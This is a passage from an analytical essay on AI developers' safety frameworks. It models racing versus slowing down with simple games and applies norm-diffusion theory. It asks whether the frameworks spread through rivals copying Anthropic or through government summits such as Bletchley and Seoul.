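Askell and her co-authors mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They consider this a worst case and not a realistic description, and they warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption true.

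They then ask what would make cooperation more likely, where "cooperating" means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it cuts safety while its rival cooperates, and *d* if both cut safety. It should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

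Five changes can encourage a company to cooperate. It can become more confident that its rival will cooperate, which raises *p*. Cooperation can become more rewarding when both companies do it (*a*) or less harmful to a company that does it alone (*b*). Cutting safety can become less rewarding when one company does it (*c*) or when both do (*d*). A fine for unsafe products lowers both *c* and *d*, while a published framework mainly raises *p*. How much raising *p* helps depends on the payoffs.

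### Three games

The example in the previous section left out the losses from a disaster, so two developers without safeguards earned more than two with them. The tables below include those losses. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down for safety or keep racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, both developers would be better off if both slowed down, but each does better by racing whatever the other does.

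| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow. Setting an example doesn't help either, because B's best reply is to race. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem. So would a penalty of more than 1 on a developer that races while the other slows, provided that each expects the other to slow. In the race-to-the-top argument, customers, staff, the press and lawmakers impose that penalty.

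In a **stag hunt**, each developer wants to slow down if the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Both developers could still get stuck racing because neither trusts the other to slow down. But if A slows down first and B can see it, B's best response is to slow down too, so leading by example works best in this game.

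Askell and colleagues point out that a prisoner's dilemma can become more like a stag hunt if the players meet repeatedly, because each can then punish cheating and reward cooperation. They add that very rapid progress in AI would leave less time for repeated interaction.

In the remaining game, **a rival welcomes others' restraint** but doesn't want to join in. Suppose A has the same preferences as in the stag hunt, but B thinks the danger is small or sees a chance to catch up.

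| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. If A slowed down alone, B would get its best outcome. B also prefers a joint race to a joint slowdown, so it would reject even a perfectly enforced agreement to slow down unless A compensated it. A could offer to do so, since a joint slowdown is 2 better than a joint race for A and only 1 worse for B. But B would gain by taking the money and racing anyway, so somebody would have to enforce the deal. Without such a deal, B would slow down only if racing carried a penalty of more than 2, which in practice probably means a law.

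### When developers can respond to each other

Several models from 2026 let companies watch each other and change course, which alters some of the earlier results. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that each keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. If the danger is low compared with the profits from going further, a company wants to continue whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger is high, it wants to stop as long as its rival stops too, as in a stag hunt. The companies could therefore move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt as their AI models become more dangerous.

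Two racing companies will go only so far if each sees immediately when the other stops, because a company that stops can expect its rival to follow. If they find out slowly, both may keep racing until a disaster happens. Finding out quickly can also cause problems, because it lets a company wait for its rival to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company suspects its rival of being the kind that never stops. When trust is low enough, this suspicion alone makes the companies race to disaster, even if both would be willing to stop. At middling levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end.

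*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which companies can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only when the leading company is ahead of safety research. Pacing here means advancing no faster than that research. The outcome depends on three quantities: *α*, how fast a company's profit grows as its own capability rises; *β*, how fast its profit falls as its rival's capability rises; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed.

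When both companies race instead of pacing, each gets extra profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the danger from racing, expressed as a single rate of disaster, is below this figure, they cannot sustain pacing. Racing against a rival that races anyway gives a company extra growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If the danger is above this higher figure, constant racing by both is not stable, because either company would gain by easing off. Between the two figures, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

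In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two figures are 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, and a company starts with a small lead. If its rival would respond to a slowdown by pacing, slowing down leads to lasting safety. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 relative to its initial profit by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing, so it keeps racing for a gain of 1.5 percent.

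Information also has a different effect here than in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams could use what they knew about each other only to decide how much risk to take. The companies here can also use it to enforce restraint. At moderate levels of danger, pacing may last only if companies release new models soon after building them, so that rivals quickly discover cheating. Reports on models that a developer uses only internally, such as some of the models covered in Anthropic's Risk Reports, could therefore make cooperation easier.

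### Which game are developers playing?

Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of the current situation. In February 2026, he wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He declined to name them and acknowledged that this could change. He thought slowing down might make sense for Anthropic if the rest of the field did the same, but he did not find it plausible that they would.

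A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also see its rival's pause as an opportunity, so this observation alone doesn't rule that game out. His position makes most sense if he means that these companies would also refuse a joint slowdown, as in the last of the three games. He also argued that the developer most likely to win a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that stops alone may lose influence over the others.

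Leading developers have said things that seem to contradict him. In January 2026, before he wrote, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Hassabis answered "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei agreed that such a pause would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. On September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

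If these executives meant what they said, their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Hassabis's answer suggests a stag hunt, because he would stop if he knew the others would. Amodei's worry about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma better, though a cautious player in a stag hunt might have the same worry.

But agreeing in public commits a developer to very little. Even a developer that intended to keep racing would have a reason to endorse a slowdown, in the hope that its rivals would slow down first. The statements also came from the biggest developers, while Karnofsky was talking about companies somewhat behind the leaders, which have more to lose from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions. By September 16, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting disagreement over the idea, and some critics warned that government intervention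 would mainly protect the established firms. The September statements therefore leave Karnofsky's claim about the companies behind the leaders intact, but his doubt that the leaders would want a joint slowdown looks weaker.

China is the hardest case. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that a law could bind all the Western companies, but that the United States and China were in something like "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them. If the two were evenly matched, he expected both to keep developing AI. He wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips, build a lead of perhaps two years, and use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe.

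In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large gap lets the leader be careful when everyone's capability is public. The same gap may make the country behind less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind pushed participants toward unsafe choices. The data did not support the expected effects of the level of risk or of participants' own attitudes to it. A game between two volunteers is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that a lead could make the leader safer and its rival more reckless.

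## How norms emerge, spread and decay

The race models treat each developer's preferences as fixed and leave out anyone who might penalize a careless developer. A defence of the norm-setting claim has to explain where that penalty comes from and why a company with no interest in a safety practice might adopt it anyway. Political scientists and sociologists have studied both questions for decades, but mostly in states, museums and other organisations that do not lose customers to faster rivals.

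### The norm life cycle

The best-known account is by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who wrote in 1998 about norms among states. They treat a norm as a shared sense of what members of a group ought to do, as distinct from what they actually do, so a state can break a norm without ending it. A good sign that a norm exists is that those who break it feel they have to explain themselves. In the 1990s, the United States gave reasons for keeping landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if nobody had objected to landmines.

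In their account, a successful norm passes through three stages.

| Stage | Who drives it | Motives | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, usually with an organisation behind them | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted, international bodies, campaigners | Wanting legitimacy, acceptance and esteem | Praise, criticism, sometimes sanctions |
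| Internalisation | Professions, officials, the law | Conformity | Habit and training |

Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, is their model of a norm entrepreneur. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for a treaty to protect wounded soldiers and medical staff. Military commanders at the time regarded captured doctors as spoils of war, so he first had to convince them that they could spare doctors and still win.

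The emergence stage ends at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Studies suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted it. Campaigners for women's suffrage won over about 20 countries between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Some 60 states supported a ban on landmines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

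Which states join also matters. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, or if other states look up to it. Britain and France made landmines, so their support for a ban counted for more than support from a country that had never owned any. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will.

After the tipping point, states adopt the norm even when nobody at home is asking for it. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but later adopters often did. Their governments wanted legitimacy at home and abroad, and their leaders wanted to be well thought of.

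A norm is internalised when people stop arguing about it and follow it almost automatically. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Many norms never get that far. The temperance movement shared many organisers with the women's suffrage campaign, but its norm never reached a tipping point.

### Why organisations grow alike

In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field end up looking so similar.

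Governments, funders and others with power over an organisation can **coerce** it into conforming. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, a public television station in New York. After the Reagan administration cut its funding, the station was under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Organisations also **imitate** each other when nobody can tell what works, because copying a respected organisation is a safe choice. And they absorb **professional standards** as people with similar training move between employers and take their ideas with them.

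In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture looking back on the paper, Powell (2023) stressed that the theory's three reasons apply only where competition is less intense and the organisations belong to a well-structured field. Where competition is fierce and the market quickly eliminates weak performers, organisations become alike because only one way of operating survives. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, adds that DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that pressures toward similarity matter more than pressures toward difference.

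All three reasons could apply to AI developers. Some governments now require safety frameworks, and engineers often move between companies. Imitation also seems likely, because no developer can show that its framework has prevented a catastrophe. A company writing its own framework therefore has little to go on except what the others have written.

### How norms weaken

Powell said that the field still needed an equally good theory of how established practices disappear. Several scholars have worked on parts of such a theory. The management scholar Christine Oliver argued in 1992 that a practice becomes vulnerable when powerful people stop benefiting from it, when it no longer seems useful, or when the group that agreed on it breaks up.

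Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn (2012) studied international norms that had disappeared and argued that unpunished violations encourage more violations, which can cascade until the norm collapses. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann (2020) concluded that disputes over how to apply a norm can strengthen it, because both sides accept that it holds, while widespread disputes over whether the norm is right tend to weaken it.

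### Who promoted safety frameworks

METR resembles Dunant's Red Cross more than any AI company does. It came up with the idea of safety frameworks, sells no models, and still drafts example frameworks and offers to help developers with their own.

Anthropic is a less typical norm entrepreneur because it competes with the companies it wants to persuade. Its leaders may well believe in the idea, but rivals have an obvious reason to suspect a marketing strategy. States can also suspect each other's motives, though a campaigner like Dunant was not selling a product.

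Finnemore and Sikkink also observe that new norms spread more easily when promoters connect them with old ones. The ban on chemical weapons, for example, benefited from a much older prohibition on poison. Anthropic similarly linked its AI Safety Levels to laboratory biosafety levels. The comparison suggested that developers of dangerous models should expect rules, as laboratories with dangerous viruses do.

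The promoters then needed platforms. Amodei presented Anthropic's policy at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments six months later. Governments and charities have created more platforms since. In September 2026, six American companies signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). New platforms keep attention on safety, but each also adds a slightly different idea of what a responsible developer should do.

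### Have safety frameworks passed the tipping point?

Of the twenty companies that have signed the Seoul commitments, twelve had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published documents, covers the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

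*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined every public version of the frameworks and found the same twelve developers in September 2026. The share is therefore 60 percent, well above the one third that Finnemore and Sikkink mention.

However, all twenty companies had promised to publish a framework, so the figure mostly shows how many kept that promise. The one-third rule applies to all states, including those that never promised anything. A better test would include developers that did not sign.

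The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading developers on safety. Five have a framework, and the institute urged the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are not Seoul signatories, so the index and the Seoul list together include 22 companies.

| Companies counted | Total | With a framework | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
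| Seoul signatories | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Leading developers in the AI Safety Index | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Both lists combined | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Seoul signatories, counting only frameworks with all nine of METR's common elements | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Adding other developers without a framework, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, would lower the combined share further, but it would take 15 more of them to bring it below a third.

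The content of the frameworks matters more. METR identified nine elements that recur across them, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all nine in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi-based G42. Requiring all nine is a strict test, and Amazon lacked only one. Still, three of the twelve frameworks did not define capability thresholds, and four did not say when the company would stop developing a model.

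Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms tend to be more effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks describe similar approaches to managing risk but differ in their thresholds, in how often companies test, and in how much they promise to do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the thresholds as ad hoc and poorly justified. Developers seem to agree that they should publish a framework, but they agree much less on what it should commit them to.

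Some critical developers also have no framework. All five American companies in the AI Safety Index have published one, but none of the three Chinese companies has, and neither has Mistral, the only European company in the index. The landmine ban could do a lot of good without the United States, because every minefield that a country did not lay spared the people who lived near it. But a developer's safeguards against biological weapons achieve much less if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model.

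### Did a cascade follow?

After a tipping point, adoption should speed up, including among companies that nobody had pushed. Zhu's list of publication dates doesn't show this pattern. Five developers had published a framework before February 2025, and seven more did so that month, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. This raised the share of signatories with a framework from 25 to 60 percent. No other developer published one over the next 19 months. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so the norm had not spread to any company that hadn't promised to follow it.

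METR and the Future of Life Institute keep track of who has complied with the norm on frameworks and publicise who has not, as the Red Cross did for the rules of war. But their disapproval doesn't seem to do companies much harm, and their approval is hard to earn. In the institute's 2026 grades, xAI received an F overall despite having a framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none, each received a D−. Even in the category for safety frameworks, xAI's D was only one step above their D−. Finnemore and Sikkink expected the actors most worried about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly. That might explain why G42 and the South Korean company Naver, which are not among the leading developers, published frameworks while DeepSeek did not.

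### What internalisation would look like

If AI developers had internalised the norm, a manager who proposed releasing a powerful new model without testing it for dangerous abilities would get the same reaction as a surgeon who proposed operating with dirty instruments. New companies would routinely publish a safety framework, and engineers would learn the tests as part of their training. Companies would rarely debate whether safeguards were worth the cost.

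There are some signs of safety norms among staff at AI companies. Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, reports that both executives and employees of these companies signed the July letter on slowing AI development. But they asked for an international framework, which suggests that they didn't expect their employers' practices to be enough. Unlike doctors and lawyers, AI engineers have no licence that they could lose for breaking their profession's rules.

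Anthropic is the obvious company to check for signs that the norm has been internalised, because it adopted the norm first. Political scientists distinguish between people who follow a rule because it serves their interests and people who have internalised it, who follow it because they think it is right for someone in their position. Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment because it would fall behind if it paused alone. That is a calculation about consequences, and the old pledge had always allowed for some version of it. GovAI points out that even the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor, and that Anthropic later widened the exception.

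So Anthropic probably never internalised a duty to pause. But outsiders had come to expect one. GovAI reports that many people thought the pledge was binding, and that some lost trust in the company when it dropped the pledge. Anthropic also defended the change at length, much as the United States defended its landmines in Korea. If defending a departure from a norm is evidence that the norm exists, then this one did, even though its first promoter probably did not feel bound by it.

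The duty to publish a framework is better established, since Anthropic now publishes more than it used to. But if most companies keep publishing because the law requires it, it will be hard to tell whether they have internalised that duty.

### Signs of decay

Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers, mainly to find out what happens to commitments after companies publish them. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. For example, Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework, and now promises one every twelve months. Google DeepMind deleted a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of progress, from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

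The developers also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks have grown in some places and loosened in others. All twelve frameworks describe plans for updates, but five of the companies have never issued a second version.

Zhu then checked whether readers could learn about each change from the company's own account of the revision. He left out xAI, which had published no such account. Companies failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

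Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. One is that a changelog may miss things because each employee sees only part of the revision, but then it should miss good and bad news about equally often. The imbalance fits better with decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that does not match what it does. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose, since the people who write changelogs may just be keener to talk about new projects. A weakness of the study is that Claude models did much of the coding and Zhu was the only person to check it, though two other models that recoded a sample also found mostly weakening.

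If companies are quieter about weakening their commitments, the norm still has some force, because a company that expected no disapproval would have little reason to be quiet. The open arguments about the norm are more mixed. When Noam Brown criticised Anthropic's tests, he was arguing about how to apply it, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect that kind of dispute to do the norm little harm. Mistral's leaders question the need for the norm, since, according to the Future of Life Institute, they play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. Anthropic is somewhere in between, because it still endorses the strongest safeguards, but not as a duty for one company acting alone.

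Panke and Petersohn's warning about unpunished violations may be the most relevant here. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all nine of METR's elements, so the companies retreating were among the norm's strongest adopters.

### How far the theory fits companies

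Finnemore and Sikkink were writing about states, but the idea of a norm cascade came from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who was interested in how people behave within one country. The theory should therefore apply to companies too. The larger difference is that companies are subject to governments. California can order OpenAI to publish a framework, but no authority could order the United States to give up landmines. So even if a norm stops spreading among developers, a government can still make it compulsory.

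The small number of companies is a more serious problem for the tipping-point test. A third of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index is three companies, and one more adopter would raise the share by 11 percentage points. The one-third figure comes from research on dozens of states over many years, and it may mean nothing in a group this small. Two governments could also gather most of the important developers in Seoul and get promises from 16 at once, which left little time for gradual imitation.

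Competition for customers raises the most doubt about comparing AI developers to states. Countries that signed the landmine treaty gave up a weapon but didn't lose citizens to countries that kept it, whereas an AI developer that delays a model can lose customers within weeks. By Powell's conditions, imitation and professional standards should matter less in such a market, and survival should matter more.

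Pressure to imitate and pressure to compete may act on different parts of a framework. Companies are likely to imitate a document's structure because it is easy to copy and nobody can show which structure works best. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a plan for updates. A company that promises to stop development could lose its market position, so competition is likely to outweigh imitation for such promises.

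## Whether rivals or governments spread the frameworks

Imitation can explain why frameworks look alike, but not necessarily why companies wrote them. In peer emulation, a developer adopts a framework because a rival did, without an outside body asking. In government brokering, it adopts one because a government convened developers and asked for a commitment. The race-to-the-top argument rests on two claims, that Anthropic set the norm and that competition makes rivals match a careful developer. If companies adopted frameworks mainly because governments asked, Anthropic could still have set the norm by giving governments something to ask for, but the claim about competition would lose its main example.

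### What each account predicts

| | Peer emulation | Government brokering |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Rivals follow the first adopter at their own pace | Companies publish just before summits and deadlines, and rarely in between |
| Wording | Rivals borrow the first adopter's terms and structure | Companies use the terms of the government's text |
| Stated reasons | Companies mention rivals or industry practice | Companies mention a request or a promise |
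| Who is left out | Companies that don't compete with the first adopter for staff or customers | Companies that governments did not invite, or that refused to sign |

Some of these signs are more reliable than others. A company that copied a competitor would probably prefer to credit a government, so an open acknowledgement of a rival is stronger evidence than the lack of one. Similarity to a government's wording can mislead if the government took its text from the first adopter. Dates are harder to misrepresent, although officials may choose a deadline that suits companies that were about to publish anyway.

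### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| September 2023 | The UK's Technology Secretary asks leading developers to describe their safety policies |
| October 27, 2023 | The UK publishes the companies' answers and its own list of good practices |
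| November 1–2, 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| Later in 2024 | Magic and Naver publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia publish frameworks around the Paris summit |
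| March 2025 to September 2026 | No other developer publishes one |

Before the rush of February 2025, only four developers had followed Anthropic in 16 months. That is roughly what government brokering predicts.

The timing of revisions shows a similar contrast. Google DeepMind updated its framework on February 4, 2025, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) linked the timing to the summit in Paris the following week. Anthropic followed its own schedule. Its first two revisions came in October 2024 and March 2025, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

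The White House commitments came first, but they can't be the source of the frameworks. DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024) lists the seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect model weights and research the risks, but not to set capability thresholds in advance or to say what they would do if a model crossed one.

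### What the Bletchley request achieved

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, asked leading AI developers to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The UK government listed nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", its general name for what Anthropic calls responsible scaling.

Along with the companies' answers, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a model of good practice. Its section on capability scaling recommended that developers assess risks before building a model, set risk thresholds and decide in advance which safeguards each threshold required. Developers would also prepare to pause if those safeguards were missing, share their assessments with governments and let outsiders check their work. METR and Anthropic had proposed much the same a month earlier. Officials said they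 had gathered practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and civil society were considering, and they made none of them compulsory.

The answers showed how far the idea had spread. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies against the 42 practices in the UK document. A company earned two points for each practice it clearly met and one for each it might have met.

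| Company | Score | State of its scaling policy in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | None published |
| Meta | 48% | None published |

The reviewers hoped that their comparison would encourage a race to the top. Within a few weeks, the companies had received a ranking, a rival's example and a government's list of what to include. OpenAI published a framework before the end of the year and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta waited until February 2025, more than 15 months after they answered the UK. Inflection also answered but has never published a framework.

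Meta had the lowest score and the most to gain from catching up, so its delay is hard to reconcile with strong competitive pressure. The delay also counts against the idea that a government request is enough to get companies to adopt frameworks. The UK had asked companies to describe their policies, and a company could comply by describing whatever it already did.

### What companies promised at Seoul

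The Seoul commitments added a promise and a date. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The framework and the practices behind it had to meet several requirements. Signatories promised to:

- assess the risks of their most capable models throughout development, including before release;
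- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, with input from trusted outsiders;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
- say what they would do if a model crossed one and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all;
- assign people and resources to carry out the policy;
- tell the public how they were applying it and what part outsiders played.

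They also reaffirmed a list of current practices that closely follows the 2023 White House commitments. The Seoul text therefore combined those commitments with the capability-scaling idea that METR, Anthropic and the UK had developed since.

Signatories could base thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or how people would use the model. They could also change their approach later, provided they announced the change and gave their reasons. Companies do not seem to have kept this last promise well, since Zhu found many weakened commitments that they had not pointed out. The text set no penalty for breaking any of these promises or for missing the deadline.

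The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, listed 16 signatories. Four more joined later, and the government added them to its official list on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The next table lists both groups alongside METR's record of what they published.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
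|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Ten of the first 16 signatories kept their promise to publish a framework by the end of February 2025, as did two of the four later signatories. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, and no company that missed the deadline has published one since.

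Some of the companies that missed the deadline had been enthusiastic in Seoul. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, said at the time that "we look forward to discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. Zhipu's chief executive called for robust safety measures. Mistral published no framework, even though its home country, France, hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

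Publication is also the easiest part of the promise to check. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) covered five leading developers that had both signed and published. Two had substantially implemented their frameworks, according to their own survey answers, and one was still doing so. The institute could not tell how far the other two had implemented theirs.

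According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commitments are often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them. The same assessment found that a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, triple the median. If competition had been pushing companies to match their rivals' best practices, the median should be much closer to that figure.

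### Did OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow Anthropic?

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging others to adopt "somewhat similar standards" and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. OpenAI's framework appeared 90 days after Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind's took two days short of eight months, which is rather long to count as a few months.

The claim also covers only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the 11 companies that GovAI counts as having adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic. Two others published later in 2024, and the remaining seven published about 17 months after Anthropic. If Anthropic's example alone had been enough, some of those seven would probably have published sooner.

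#### OpenAI

OpenAI provides the best evidence for Anthropic's race-to-the-top argument. When it published the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) recognised other organisations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Less than two months earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had found that only Anthropic had published such a policy, so OpenAI was almost certainly acknowledging its competitor.

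Like Anthropic, OpenAI used an unusual unit, effective compute, to decide when to retest its models. Anthropic had planned to test after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI chose any increase of more than double. But OpenAI did not copy the whole scheme. Anthropic gave each model one overall safety level, while OpenAI gave it separate ratings, from low to critical, for cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing a model that still rated critical.

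OpenAI had started some of this before Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy. In its update for the UK summit, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft, that had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability and had already reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI noted that the board had some of the features discussed in connection with responsible scaling policies. It said it avoided Anthropic's name for these policies because a model's abilities can grow sharply without any increase in scale.

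The government's part in OpenAI's decision is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced in October 2023 that the company was working on a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which later became the Preparedness Framework. That was only five weeks after Anthropic's policy and just before the Bletchley summit. When the framework came out, OpenAI described it as one way of meeting its White House commitments. But those commitments had not asked for a framework, so they can't explain why OpenAI wrote one.

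#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's timing suggests that governments prompted its framework. In its answer to the UK, Google DeepMind (2023) said a team was exploring how to sort models into risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. The company would assign a model to a category before training, based on its projected performance. This looked a lot like Anthropic's safety levels, which were then five weeks old. But Google DeepMind took almost seven more months to publish a framework, and it did so four days before the Seoul summit.

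DeepMind's own explanations also mention governments more than rivals. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says the framework follows "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the UK's term, and does not mention Anthropic. Three days later, *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024) said the company had introduced the framework to contribute to discussions about shared ways of managing risk. In the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, one critic found the framework so thin that he hoped the company had rushed it out for the summit and would follow it with something stronger.

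The framework's contents show more of a rival's influence. In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) planned tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training on a finished model. Anthropic also used a three-month interval. If safeguards were not ready when a model approached a threshold, Google DeepMind would pause development or release, or add other precautions. These ideas could have come from METR as easily as from Anthropic, since both companies knew METR's work. From February 2025, Google DeepMind linked to the UK's document, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry body together, and that list is probably the most accurate account of the framework's origins.

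Rivals may also have influenced Anthropic, the first company to adopt a framework. Google DeepMind listed dangerous abilities and levels of safeguards separately in May 2024, and Anthropic made the same separation in its own policy that October. The dates alone don't prove that Anthropic copied the idea.

### How companies explained themselves

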